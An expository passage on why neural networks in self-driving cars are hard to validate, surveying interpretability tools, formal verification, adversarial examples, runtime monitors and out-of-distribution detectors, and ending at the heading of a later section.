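People call a model opaque for several reasons, and full disclosure removes only some of them. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016): deliberate secrecy, the public's lack of technical training, and a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and the way people reason. The third covers both the size of these systems and the absence of human concepts that match what they compute. It helps to treat size and missing concepts separately because they have different remedies.

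When a classifier is opaque only because its owner keeps it secret, disclosure solves the problem. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Its owner keeps the formula secret, but Rudin judges from the documentation that people could follow it if they were allowed to see it. If a regulator lacks the expertise to understand a classifier, it can hire engineers.

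Scale is harder to deal with, but more people and faster computers help. Reading 25 million weights at one per second would take one person about 289 days, so 300 people could finish in a day. They still might not know how the model responds to a pedestrian. More readers won't help if no human concept corresponds to what the model computes.

### A linear classifier with 150,528 readable weights

The simplest image classifier shows this last kind of opacity on its own. It gives each pixel one weight for red, one for green and one for blue, which makes 224 × 224 × 3, or 150,528 weights. It multiplies each brightness value x by its weight w, adds up the results with a constant b, and reports a pedestrian if the total is above zero:

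score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₅₀₅₂₈x₁₅₀₅₂₈ + b

Every weight has an exact meaning, which is how much the score rises when one pixel gets brighter in one colour. An assessor can even prove things about all images. If no brightness value changes by more than 1 per cent of its range, for instance, the score can't change by more than 1 per cent of the sum of the weights' sizes, ignoring their signs. (Proofs of this sort are possible for some neural networks too, though they take far more work.)

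An inspector still can't tell from the weights what a pedestrian is. A given pixel may fall on a coat in one image and on tarmac in the next, so its weight can't represent coats, tarmac or people. If a pedestrian takes a step to the left, different weights apply. If a person slightly brighter than a plain grey background raises the score by 3, a person darker than the background by the same amount, in the same spot, must lower it by 3, although the outline is the same.

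That last fact proves that the classifier would be a poor pedestrian detector, so reading the weights was useful. But the assessor proved it using the idea that a person in dark clothes and a person in light clothes are both people, and nothing in the model's 150,528 numbers corresponds to that idea.

### The 25 million weights of ResNet-50

Neural networks handle changes in a pedestrian's position by sliding filters, which are small grids of weights, across the whole image. The image classifier ResNet-50 has 64 filters in its first layer. Each covers a patch of 7 by 7 pixels in three colours and so has 147 weights, which makes 9,408 for the layer. Because these weights multiply pixels directly, an assessor can display each filter as a tiny colour picture. Many show stripes at some angle, which means the filter responds to edges in that direction. Others show patches of contrasting colour.

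These 9,408 weights are less than 0.04 per cent of the total. The rest multiply the outputs of earlier filters.

| Part of ResNet-50 | Weights | What each weight multiplies |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | 9,408 | The brightness of one pixel in one colour |
| One of the larger layers near the end | 2,359,296 | The output of one of 512 filters in the layer before |
| Final layer | 2,048,000 | One of 2,048 numbers that summarise the image |

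A filter in the larger layer has 3 × 3 × 512 weights, and 512 channels are too many to display as a colour picture. One of its weights might mean that the output rises when filter 317 in the previous layer responds at the top left. To understand that, the assessor has to know what filter 317 responds to, which depends on the filters before it, and so on back to the pixels. Each of the final layer's 1,000 outputs has a label, such as "sports car", but its 2,048 inputs have none.

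Even the readable part is of limited use, because knowing that a network detects vertical edges does not explain how it distinguishes kerbs, lamp posts and trouser legs, which all have such edges. Researchers have therefore developed tools to inspect the intermediate layers.

### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the parts of an image that influenced a network's answer. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much a slight change to each pixel would change the score for a label. The map colours the pixels with the largest effect, so a map for "pedestrian" might highlight a head and two legs, which looks reassuring.

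Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output backwards, and drew the maps again. A map that explains the network should change as the learned weights are replaced. Maps from the plain gradient did change, and so did those from GradCAM, a method that works from the last layer of filters. But Guided Backpropagation, which produces sharper pictures by discarding negative values as it works back through the network, gave nearly the same map for the randomized network as for the trained one. Integrated Gradients fell in between. A bird's outline stayed visible in its maps, but the pixels marked as counting for or against the label no longer matched those in the original map.

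In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the answers and did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. Its maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which involves no learning. People tend to find such maps convincing because they expect a working network to respond to an object's edges.

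The checks are disputed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided Backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. Results also vary with the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues applied four methods to three detectors, which are closer to what a car uses because they locate objects as well as naming them. All four methods did well on EfficientDet-D0. Guided Backpropagation did badly on Faster R-CNN, where the maps from the randomised network showed a checkerboard pattern. The comparison used only 15 images and relied partly on judgement by eye, but it suggests that an assessor should repeat the checks on the car's own detector.

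A method that passes may still produce misleading maps. Passing shows that a map depends on the weights, but the assessor wants to know whether the map is correct, and nobody has a correct one to compare it with. Rudin adds that a map shows where the relevant pixels are but not how the network uses them. In one example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on a photograph of a husky.

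*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general limit. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, another common method, divide up the difference between the network's score for an image and its score for a baseline, such as a black image. Suppose only the brightness of a pedestrian's coat matters, and the score is 0.1 for a black coat and 0.9 for the actual one. Both methods then attribute 0.8 to the coat's brightness, whether a slightly brighter coat would raise the score or sharply lower it. The paper shows that, for models as flexible as neural networks, someone who relies on such attributions to predict how the model responds to small changes can't be sure of doing better than guessing.

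They recommend testing the model directly, many times. An assessor who suspects that a detector relies on painted crossings can erase the crossing from an image and run the detector again. This shows whether the detector relied on the crossing in that image, without requiring a theory of saliency. A saliency map can still suggest what to erase. Rudin describes a medical network that picked up on the word "portable" printed on X-rays, and a map that highlighted the word would have been reason enough to investigate.

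Maps and edited images support claims only about the cases examined. Even if a thousand maps highlight the pedestrian, the network may respond to the crossing in the next image. But a single map that highlights the crossing is enough to establish a fault if erasing the crossing from the image confirms the result.

### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation is meant to show what one unit of a network (a single filter or neuron) detects in general. An algorithm starts from an image of random noise and adjusts it step by step to make the unit respond as strongly as possible. The result may look like fur or wheels, which suggests that the unit detects fur or wheels wherever they occur.

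Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (*Don't trust your eyes*, 2023) tested whether a network processes these synthetic images as it processes photographs. They visualised the units that stand for labels in Inception-V1, an older image classifier. A good visualisation of "cat" should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. Through the first two-thirds of the network, however, the activations from a visualisation were no closer to those from photographs of the same class than activations from unrelated photographs were. The similarity rose only in the last third.

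Better pictures would not solve the problem, because the image that produces the strongest response is of little use for predicting the responses to other images. For the linear classifier, the highest-scoring image is white wherever a weight is positive and black wherever it is negative, so it shows the sign of each weight but not its size. Geirhos and colleagues proved that for neural networks in general, even someone who knows which images produce the strongest and weakest responses cannot reliably predict whether the response to a new image will be closer to the strongest or the weakest.

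Feature visualisation therefore can't support a claim about all inputs, even though its results look like such a claim. Geirhos and colleagues recommend it for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, which an assessor would then have to test another way. Theoretical work has also shown that even full inspection of a model can miss behaviour that somebody planted.

### Circuits and features in driving models

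Another approach is to look for circuits within the network, which are groups of connected units that together do an identifiable job. In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues traced a circuit that detects cars in Inception-V1. Separate units responded to windows, car bodies and wheels, and the weights combined them so that the car unit responded most strongly to windows above wheels. This is much closer to what an assessor wants, because it gives a reason in human terms and the same weights apply to every image. However, the researchers named the units "window" and "wheel" by looking at examples, so the explanation may not hold for kinds of images they did not examine.

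Most units are harder to name. The network that Olah and colleagues studied passed its car information on to units that mainly responded to dogs. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), on end-to-end driving models, explains that networks often learn more features than they have units, so a single unit ends up encoding several unrelated things. Researchers try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of patterns called a dictionary:

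x ≈ Dz

Here x is the set of unit outputs for one input, D is the dictionary of patterns and z specifies how much of each pattern to use. The dictionary has more patterns than there are units, but z is mostly zeros, so only a few patterns contribute to each x. Ideally each pattern, or feature, then corresponds to one thing, such as a red light.

In late 2026, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues built a small end-to-end driving model with one camera and extracted features from it, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. The features fell into four groups that predicted with 98.3 per cent accuracy whether the route was straight on, left or right. This shows that the features are organised, but it is weak evidence about perception because the model receives the route as an input. The camera image accounted for 14.3 per cent of the variation in the features directly and another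 18.5 per cent in combination with other inputs. The route and the car's recent motion accounted for the remaining two-thirds.

Gagvani and colleagues also edited the images. Turning a green light red changed the model's plan from driving on to stopping, and a few features changed sharply. They then amplified individual features to see whether those that responded to red lights, stop signs or pedestrians made the car brake. The effect on braking had the expected sign in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about half for guessing. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so the response predicted only about 3 per cent of the variation in the effect. The tests were also open-loop, so the model's plans never affected its later inputs.

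*Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied three larger models that predict how a traffic scene will develop and also choose actions. On one of the two datasets, the best dictionary reproduced 67 per cent of the variation in the models' internal activity but only 46 per cent of the change from one moment to the next, which is a serious gap in a task that depends on motion. The percentages don't show whether the missing part is unimportant noise or includes whatever decides a rare case.

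Tao and colleagues compared the features with labels for cars, roads and traffic lights in 300 images to test whether the features matched real things. Other learned perception models had supplied some of those labels, so the comparison partly checked one opaque model against another. The researchers also prevented simulated collisions in two scenes by changing selected features. This suggests that those features affected the driving in those scenes, but the researchers had chosen both scenes from the data they used to fit their method.

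Of these tools, only feature and circuit analysis could eventually support claims about all inputs. That would require a description of the model that omits nothing important and feature labels that stay accurate in conditions nobody has examined. Research on driving models had achieved neither by the end of 2026.

### Governing a model without explaining it

Joshua Kroll, lead author on *Accountable Algorithms*, thinks the search for explanations is largely a distraction. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that people build software for a purpose, and that somebody decides it is fit for that purpose before using it. A regulator can demand the reasons for that decision, including which requirements the company set, which alternatives it rejected, and how it knows that the system meets the requirements in practice. Kroll also wants continued measurement of the system's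 inputs, outputs and effects on people.

None of this requires anyone to explain a particular output. Kroll notes that complex aircraft systems come with strong safety guarantees, so complexity doesn't excuse the lack of them. A company that can't show why its system is adequate shouldn't use it, and calling the system inscrutable only hides what may be malpractice. Explanations can even do harm, because a system that explains its answers will also produce plausible explanations for the wrong ones, and people tend to trust computers.

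The argument works well for some failures of perception. A reader can discover from SMIRK's design documents, without inspecting any weights, that its training data contained nobody in a wheelchair. The argument also rightly puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer.

It works less well when the fault is in what the network learned. Kroll gives the example of a lender whose model scores borrowers by the quality of their clothes. Clothes may be correlated with income but don't make anyone creditworthy, so a reviewer should reject the model. If clothing is an item on the application form, the reviewer can see it there. A pedestrian detector's inputs are pixels, which don't show whether the network relies on painted crossings. Finding that out takes either the kind of inspection that Kroll hoped to avoid or a test designed by someone who already suspects it.

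Kroll's comparison with aircraft also depends on a specification. Kroll argues that meeting a specification shows a system is fit for use if the specification properly reflects the system's purpose. Developers can write such a specification for an aircraft's control surfaces, but nobody has written a full one for recognising pedestrians. Kroll admits that how to test machine learning models from the inside "is far from settled". An honest manufacturer could therefore follow good practice at every stage and still lack evidence about images unlike those it tested. The regulator would know whom to hold responsible, which is valuable, but would be no better able to predict what the car will do.

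### Models designed to be interpretable

Rudin instead concludes from the failures of explanation that developers should stop using models that need explaining. An explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead. If an explanation is right 90 per cent of the time, users can't tell which 10 per cent of cases it gets wrong. An interpretable model avoids this problem because its explanation is the calculation it performs.

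Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are less accurate, at least for data whose features are already meaningful. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predict rearrest about as well. Rudin also argues more generally that when many different models fit the data almost equally well, people can probably understand at least one of them. Regulators could then ban opaque models for high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable one exists.

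D'Amour and colleagues' experiments confirm that many different networks can fit the same images equally well. But this large set of networks can contain an understandable pedestrian detector only if there is an understandable way of getting from pixels to pedestrians, and defining a pedestrian by legs and torso did not provide one. Rudin accepts that vision is different and that an interpretable vision model has no clear definition. A model with few terms is easy to follow when the terms are age and previous offences, but a vision model that used only a few pixels would make no sense.

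Rudin proposes networks that classify images by comparing them with examples. The network picks out parts of training images as prototypes, such as the typical head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then scores how closely parts of a new image resemble the prototypes and adds up the scores. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the opaque networks they were based on.

A pedestrian detector built this way would give an assessor a finite list of prototypes that applies to every image, which no saliency map can provide. If one of the prototypes is a stretch of painted crossing, the assessor can tell that the detector uses crossings as a shortcut, without waiting for a test image to expose it. A list with no wheelchairs would also be a warning. But the network learns what counts as a resemblance using the same kind of layers as any other network, so the assessor can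 see that the detector rated a patch of fog as similar to a prototype of a coat without seeing why.

More recent designs have a similar limit. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a network built to show how much each patch of an image contributes to its output. The network's contribution maps changed considerably when the researchers randomised its weights, as faithful maps should. This gives an assessor more confidence in the maps, but they still show only where the evidence is, not how the network uses it.

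Rudin's case is much stronger for the decision model than for the perception model. The decision model takes the distances and speeds that perception produces, which people can understand, so a rule such as SMIRK's four-second limit is easy to read and test. Developers who keep perception and decisions separate can therefore confine the opacity to perception, whereas in an end-to-end model the braking decision is opaque too.

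### Human drivers are opaque too

Driving examiners pass people without inspecting their neurons or knowing how they recognise a cyclist, and the drivers don't know either. Human minds are often opaque to one another and even to themselves, as noted in an essay on the academic blog Crooked Timber (2026), so no one could have a licence if opacity disqualified a driver.

A common answer is that people can at least be questioned. The United Nations University essay *rational opacity governing intelligence beyond understanding* argues that people can challenge, appeal against and eventually overturn a flawed human judgement, but have little opportunity to do so when an algorithm makes millions of decisions a day. This difference matters for courts and welfare offices, but it is a weaker answer for driving, where a perception error takes a fraction of a second and the driver's account afterwards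 may be a sincere guess.

A network is in some ways easier to examine than a person, because an assessor can repeat a scene without earlier attempts affecting its response. Kroll and colleagues similarly argue that prejudice is hard to find in a human official but can be looked for in a program. Given this comparison with people, a car should not have to explain each of its decisions before it is allowed on the road.

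A network may still need more scrutiny than a learner driver. Examiners don't have to explain how a learner's vision works because they already know how human vision behaves. An assessor has no such knowledge of a network and must get evidence from testing or inspection. Some of that evidence may no longer apply after the developer retrains the network.

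## Proving properties of the model or guarding it with a simpler one

A verifier is a program that analyses a network's arithmetic and proves that the outputs obey a rule for every input in some range. For narrow questions, it can establish how the network will treat images that nobody has tried, which road tests and inspection cannot do. Engineers can also leave the network unproved and guard it with a simpler component. Both methods replace the human standard with a rule that a computer can check, and any such rule omits part of that standard.

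### How a verifier bounds a network's outputs

Most verifiers handle networks whose units use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A network with two ReLU units that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs 0. Suppose a verifier has to prove that the output never exceeds 0.1 when x is between −1 and 1.

The simplest method calculates the range of each unit's output and combines the ranges. Each unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, so the difference must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the rule, because the calculation doesn't use the fact that both units receive the same x and so allows one to output 1 while the other outputs 0.

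A better method keeps x in the calculation by fitting each unit between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never more than (x + 1)/2 and never less than x/2. The difference is therefore at most

(x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2

and, by the same reasoning, at least −1/2. The range is half as wide but still too loose, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If x is negative, both units output 0. If x is positive, both output x, and x − x is 0. The rule holds in both cases, which completes the proof.

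Leading verifiers do this for networks with millions of weights, splitting cases only where the bounds are too loose. A run ends with a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the rule) or a timeout.

Splitting can produce too many cases to check. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off units, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives 2ⁿ as the worst case for a method that checks every combination, but other methods can check fewer.

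In general, the problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but no known method is guaranteed to find one or rule it out in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. One set of questions in the annual contest for verifiers shows why. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the set's designer turned 100 logic puzzles into networks, each of which breaks its rule only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle. Four tools solved all 100, so a problem that is hard in the worst case can still be manageable in practice.

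### Rules for an aircraft collision-avoidance system

Verification has worked best on ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was large for certified aircraft computers. They then trained 45 small networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes, to imitate the table.

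Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers as input: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network to use. The network scores five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

Every input has a physical meaning, so engineers can write rules as ranges of numbers. One rule requires a strong right turn if another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Earlier tests had covered 1.5 million simulated encounters, but could not rule out a bad instruction in a situation they had not covered.

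In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten rules with a verifier that first solves the problem without the ReLU constraints. It then repairs the units whose values don't fit, and splits into cases only those that repeatedly need repair. It often had to split only about a tenth of the units. The strong-right rule, which applies to a single network, took more than five hours to prove. Another rule took about 110 hours for 41 networks, and the verifier ran out of time on the other four.

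Under the second rule, "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring instruction when an intruder is far away and much slower. The verifier found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks for which it reported a result. But the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is distant, and the researchers report that this turned out to be acceptable. The rule was exact and checkable but still wrong, which shows that formal rules need validation as much as a dictionary definition of "pedestrian" does.

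The ten rules also cover only selected situations, and each concerns a single piece of advice. Even if all of them held, they would not prove that two aircraft following the advice never collide.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks within the limit of 116 seconds per question. One of them, PyRAT, often needed less than three seconds. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, had mixed results on the competition's image-processing networks.

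| Networks | Questions | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Simplified object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Indoor objects seen by a slightly moved camera | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

VGG-16 has 138 million weights, so size alone no longer prevents a network from being verified. The object detector is a cut-down version of an older design and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, far smaller than a car's camera produces. The traffic sign networks are much smaller than VGG-16, and one recognises more than 96 per cent of German test signs, yet no tool proved any rule about them. The 36 counterexamples are still useful because each gives the developer an image the network gets wrong.

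The proofs depend on the verifier being correct. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none in the main contest, although its creators had built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

Ladner and colleagues usually don't know the right answers, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool finds a counterexample. On 200 questions about one type of image classifier, a tool called ACT reported 200 proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 123. Nobody found a counterexample, so ACT got full marks. A certifier should want stronger evidence, such as a written proof that a separate program can check, which the organisers name as a long-term goal. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer in a vehicle rounds its numbers, so an input very close to a limit could fall on the wrong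 side of it.

### Adversarial examples and local robustness

The properties researchers check in image networks are much narrower than those they check in aircraft systems. An ACAS Xu rule can cover every aircraft approaching from the left within a certain distance. Nobody can specify the range of pixel values that corresponds to "a pedestrian approaching from the left", so researchers start from one photograph and check whether small changes to it can alter the network's classification.

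Researchers began asking whether small changes to an input could change a network's output because such changes often did. *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Christian Szegedy and colleagues, 2013) showed that changes too small for people to notice could make a network misclassify an image. Images altered this way are called adversarial examples.

The linear classifier with 150,528 weights shows how this can happen. Suppose its weights have an average size of 0.01 and brightness runs from 0 to 1. An attacker changes every brightness value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each change adds almost nothing, but together they raise the score by

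150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If a real pedestrian raises the score by 3, an invisible pattern can count for almost twice as much as a person.

Attackers can fool a car's perception network without access to the car's computer. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) mentions black lines that someone could paint on a road so that a network takes them for lane markings.

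A network is locally robust at an image x if no small change alters its label. For a limit ε, the rule is:

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every brightness value i, then label(x′) = label(x)

A verifier can prove this for all the permitted changes at once. If ε is two brightness steps, each value can take up to five levels, so a proof for one colour image of 224 by 224 pixels covers as many as 5^150,528 images.

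Training a network to make such proofs possible lowers its accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen trained networks this way on small pictures in ten categories. With ε at 2/255, one network labelled 83.5 per cent of unaltered test pictures correctly, and the verifier could prove that 66.0 per cent were labelled correctly and would remain so under any change within ε. With ε at 8/255, about 3 per cent of the brightness range, a network of the same design labelled 57.2 per cent correctly, and the proofs covered 35.5 per cent.

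A robustness proof doesn't show that the label is right. If a detector labels a wheelchair user as a bicycle, a verifier may well prove that no small change to the picture alters that label. Kaulen's figures include only pictures that the model and a person labelled the same way, which avoids this problem but limits the figures to pictures somebody has already labelled.

The proof also doesn't extend to new scenes. The 5^150,528 images all look the same to a person, and all show the same pedestrian in the same place. If the pedestrian moves one pixel to the left, a value at the edge of a dark coat might jump by 100 steps, and the proof would no longer cover the image. The competition's indoor test does cover camera movement, but the movement is as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 108 km/h travels in a third of a microsecond. Such changes are tiny compared with the frost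 and blur that people can see through.

### Specifying the car's behaviour instead of the pedestrian

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry, 2016) identifies the underlying problem, which is that verifying a pedestrian detector requires a formula that defines "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, and nobody has one. Anyone who had such a formula could use it as the detector instead of training a network.

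One proposal is to write the specification for the whole vehicle. A rule such as "The car shall stay at least two metres from every object on the road" refers to positions, which engineers can read exactly from a simulator, and not to pixels. They can then work backwards to find which perception errors would make the car break the rule.

In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) analysed a simulated emergency braking system twice, once with a classifier that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. If the car is safe either way, or crashes either way, the classifier makes no difference, so they looked for its errors only in the situations where the two results differed.

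For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop, so it will hit someone who steps out 15 metres ahead however good its detector is. If someone crosses 200 metres ahead and is off the road five seconds later, the car will miss them even if it never detects them. The detector matters only in the cases between these, which are far fewer than all possible images.

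This makes the requirement checkable and shows developers which errors are dangerous. But a proof about the car must still connect a position on the road to the image the camera would record there. One set of competition problems, about an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera, makes this connection with a second network. This network, a learned image generator, takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent all other variation, and produces the image that the steering network receives. A verifier can treat the two networks as one with four inputs, three fewer than the full ACAS Xu system has.

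Nine tools settled all 60 of these questions, with 59 proofs and one counterexample. The rules require the steering command to stay close to a simple formula, which researchers can analyse instead of the network. However, the proofs cover only pictures the generator can produce. Two numbers can't represent every combination of rain, shadow and tyre marks, and nobody has proved that the generator's pictures match what a real camera would record.

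Even for a whole vehicle, someone has to translate the standard into a formula. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, concluded that engineers could not yet turn written standards into specifications that checking tools accept. Britain's draft requirement for "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action" would be no easier to translate. If a rule covers "every object", engineers don't have to define a pedestrian, but the car must then treat a plastic bag the same way as a child.

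### Monitor and actuator pairs

Engineers who can't prove enough about a network can limit the damage it does. In a monitor and actuator pair, the actuator performs the task, and a runtime monitor shuts the actuator down or takes over if it breaks a limit. Koopman and Wagner recommended this arrangement for autonomous vehicles in 2016. Only the monitor has to meet the most demanding safety standard, provided that it catches every dangerous fault in the actuator. A monitor with a few hundred lines of ordinary code can have a written specification and conventional tests, even if the actuator is a network with millions of weights.

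Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a mobile robot in a factory that must not collide with anyone. A laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the monitor stops the robot if that distance is less than it needs for braking:

braking distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

A robot moving at 5 m/s needs about 4 metres to stop, assuming a half-second delay and a deceleration of 8 m/s². Engineers can check this rule completely, and it protects people in wheelchairs and Halloween costumes as well as anyone else, because it doesn't depend on recognising them.

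The monitor also needs a safe action to take when it intervenes. A factory robot can stop, but a car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway may cause a crash, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. Cars and aircraft therefore need a backup that can keep driving or flying for a while, and the backup needs its own validation.

Many monitors check only decisions. They compare the planned path with the perception model's list of objects and reject a plan that passes too close to one. This is a good defence against a faulty decision model, but if the perception model has missed a pedestrian, the monitor will approve a path that hits them. Ferreira and colleagues observe that traditional safety monitors often rely on perception without checking it.

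### Safety nets for aircraft networks

In aviation, engineers have built a guard that supplies the right answer instead of stopping the machine. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) tested this guard on simplified, public versions of two collision-avoidance systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. As with ACAS Xu, a table already contains the correct advice for each situation.

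The researchers, from the German aerospace centre DLR, trained networks on the entire table and then checked every entry. Wherever a network gave the wrong advice, they stored the correct entry in a small exceptions table. In flight, the system looks in that table first and uses the network only if the situation isn't there.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Situations in the full table | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
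| Networks correct on their own | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions stored (approximate) | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Networks and exceptions together | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the full table in every listed situation, so its miss rate there is zero. A less accurate network would be just as safe but would need a larger exceptions table. Distribution shift isn't a concern within the table either, because the networks have trained on every entry and don't have to generalise.

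Real aircraft also fly between the listed situations. The system rounds each actual situation to the nearest entry, and the guarantee doesn't cover the effect of rounding. The turning system has 41 values for the direction of the other aircraft, roughly nine degrees apart, so rounding can misplace an aircraft 10,000 feet away by nearly 800 feet. An earlier safety net by another team dealt with this by combining both methods. It used verifiers to check whether the network gave acceptable advice throughout each of 304,000 boxes of situations, and stored the boxes where they could not confirm that it did.

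The public systems are also much smaller than the real ones. For example, the turning system fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues warn that a full version would need far more memory.

A car's perception model can't have a safety net of this kind because nobody has a table with the correct label for every possible image. If such a table existed, there would be no specification problem.

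### Detecting unfamiliar input

For images, developers often settle for a guard that detects inputs unlike the training data. The guard might examine the image itself, the activity inside the network, or the network's output. SMIRK's runtime monitor, for example, rejects detections that don't resemble its training data.

The simplest version measures the network's confidence in its preferred label and raises an alarm when that confidence is low. This often fails because networks can assign high confidence to wrong labels. Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant (2018) improved on it in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. Their method, ODIN, rescales the network's scores and slightly alters the image to favour the preferred label. Confidence tends to rise more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which makes the two easier to separate.

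In one test of ODIN, the network had learned to sort small pictures into ten categories, and the unfamiliar pictures came from a different collection. With the threshold set so that 5 per cent of familiar pictures caused a false alarm, the simple method missed 34.7 per cent of the unfamiliar pictures and ODIN missed 4.3 per cent. Later methods may do better, but telling two collections of pictures apart is probably easier than noticing one unusual pedestrian on an ordinary street.

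Even ODIN's error rates would be hard to tolerate in a car. At ten images a second, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent means a false alarm every two seconds on average. If one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, only about one alarm in 520 will be genuine. Developers can raise the threshold or wait for several alarms in a row, but either change will make the guard miss more unfamiliar images or react later.

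A monitor that rejects unfamiliar input doesn't necessarily reject wrong answers, which is what the assessor wants it to do. Ferreira and colleagues stress that unfamiliar images can be harmless and familiar ones dangerous. A network that learned pedestrians in summer clothes may still recognise someone in a winter coat, making the alarm needless. When they wrote, the best classifier on a standard set of photographs was about 91 per cent accurate on familiar kinds of test images, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar input would have caught none of its errors on those images. They therefore recommend judging monitors by how many wrong predictions they catch.

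### Whether the monitor needs perception too

The main objection to guarding a perception model is that the guard must detect what is in front of the car. If it needs a camera and a trained network to do that, the assessor has two opaque models to validate.

The objection is weaker when the guard has an easier task than the model. A laser can detect that something is 20 metres ahead without any training data, and at low speed that may be enough, because stopping is a reasonable response to almost anything. The factory robot's monitor works for this reason, and the same rule could protect people from a slow shuttle bus.

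At higher speeds, the guard needs more information about what is ahead. Under the braking formula above, a car needs about 22 metres to stop at 54 km/h and about 71 metres at 108 km/h. On a bend, the 71 metres straight ahead may contain a parked car, a road sign and a hedge, none of them in the car's way. Ferreira and colleagues describe an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A simple laser signal can't distinguish the two, and they consider stopping for every object too conservative. Raw camera pixels don't solve this either, because something has to interpret them.

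SMIRK's design reflects this dilemma. Its radar and four-second rule could have formed a complete braking system with no learned parts. The developers added a neural network to prevent needless braking, which they considered dangerous, but this gave them the problem of defining a pedestrian.

A second sensor helps if it fails at different times from the first. Suppose a camera system and a laser system each miss one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both will miss the same person once in a million encounters. But dark clothing at night, for example, can affect both sensors. If the laser misses one in ten of the people the camera misses, both will miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters, a hundred times as often.

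Engineers can't assume that the camera and laser fail independently, and proving it takes a lot of data. By the 3/r rule, they need about 3,000 camera misses, all caught by the laser, to show that the laser misses no more than one in 1,000 of the people the camera misses. If the camera misses one person per 1,000 encounters, collecting those misses takes three million encounters, as many as testing the two systems together. Engineers can shorten the test by causing camera failures on purpose, with low sun, a dirty lens or dark clothing at night, but only for the causes they have thought of.

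## Building and judging the case for certification

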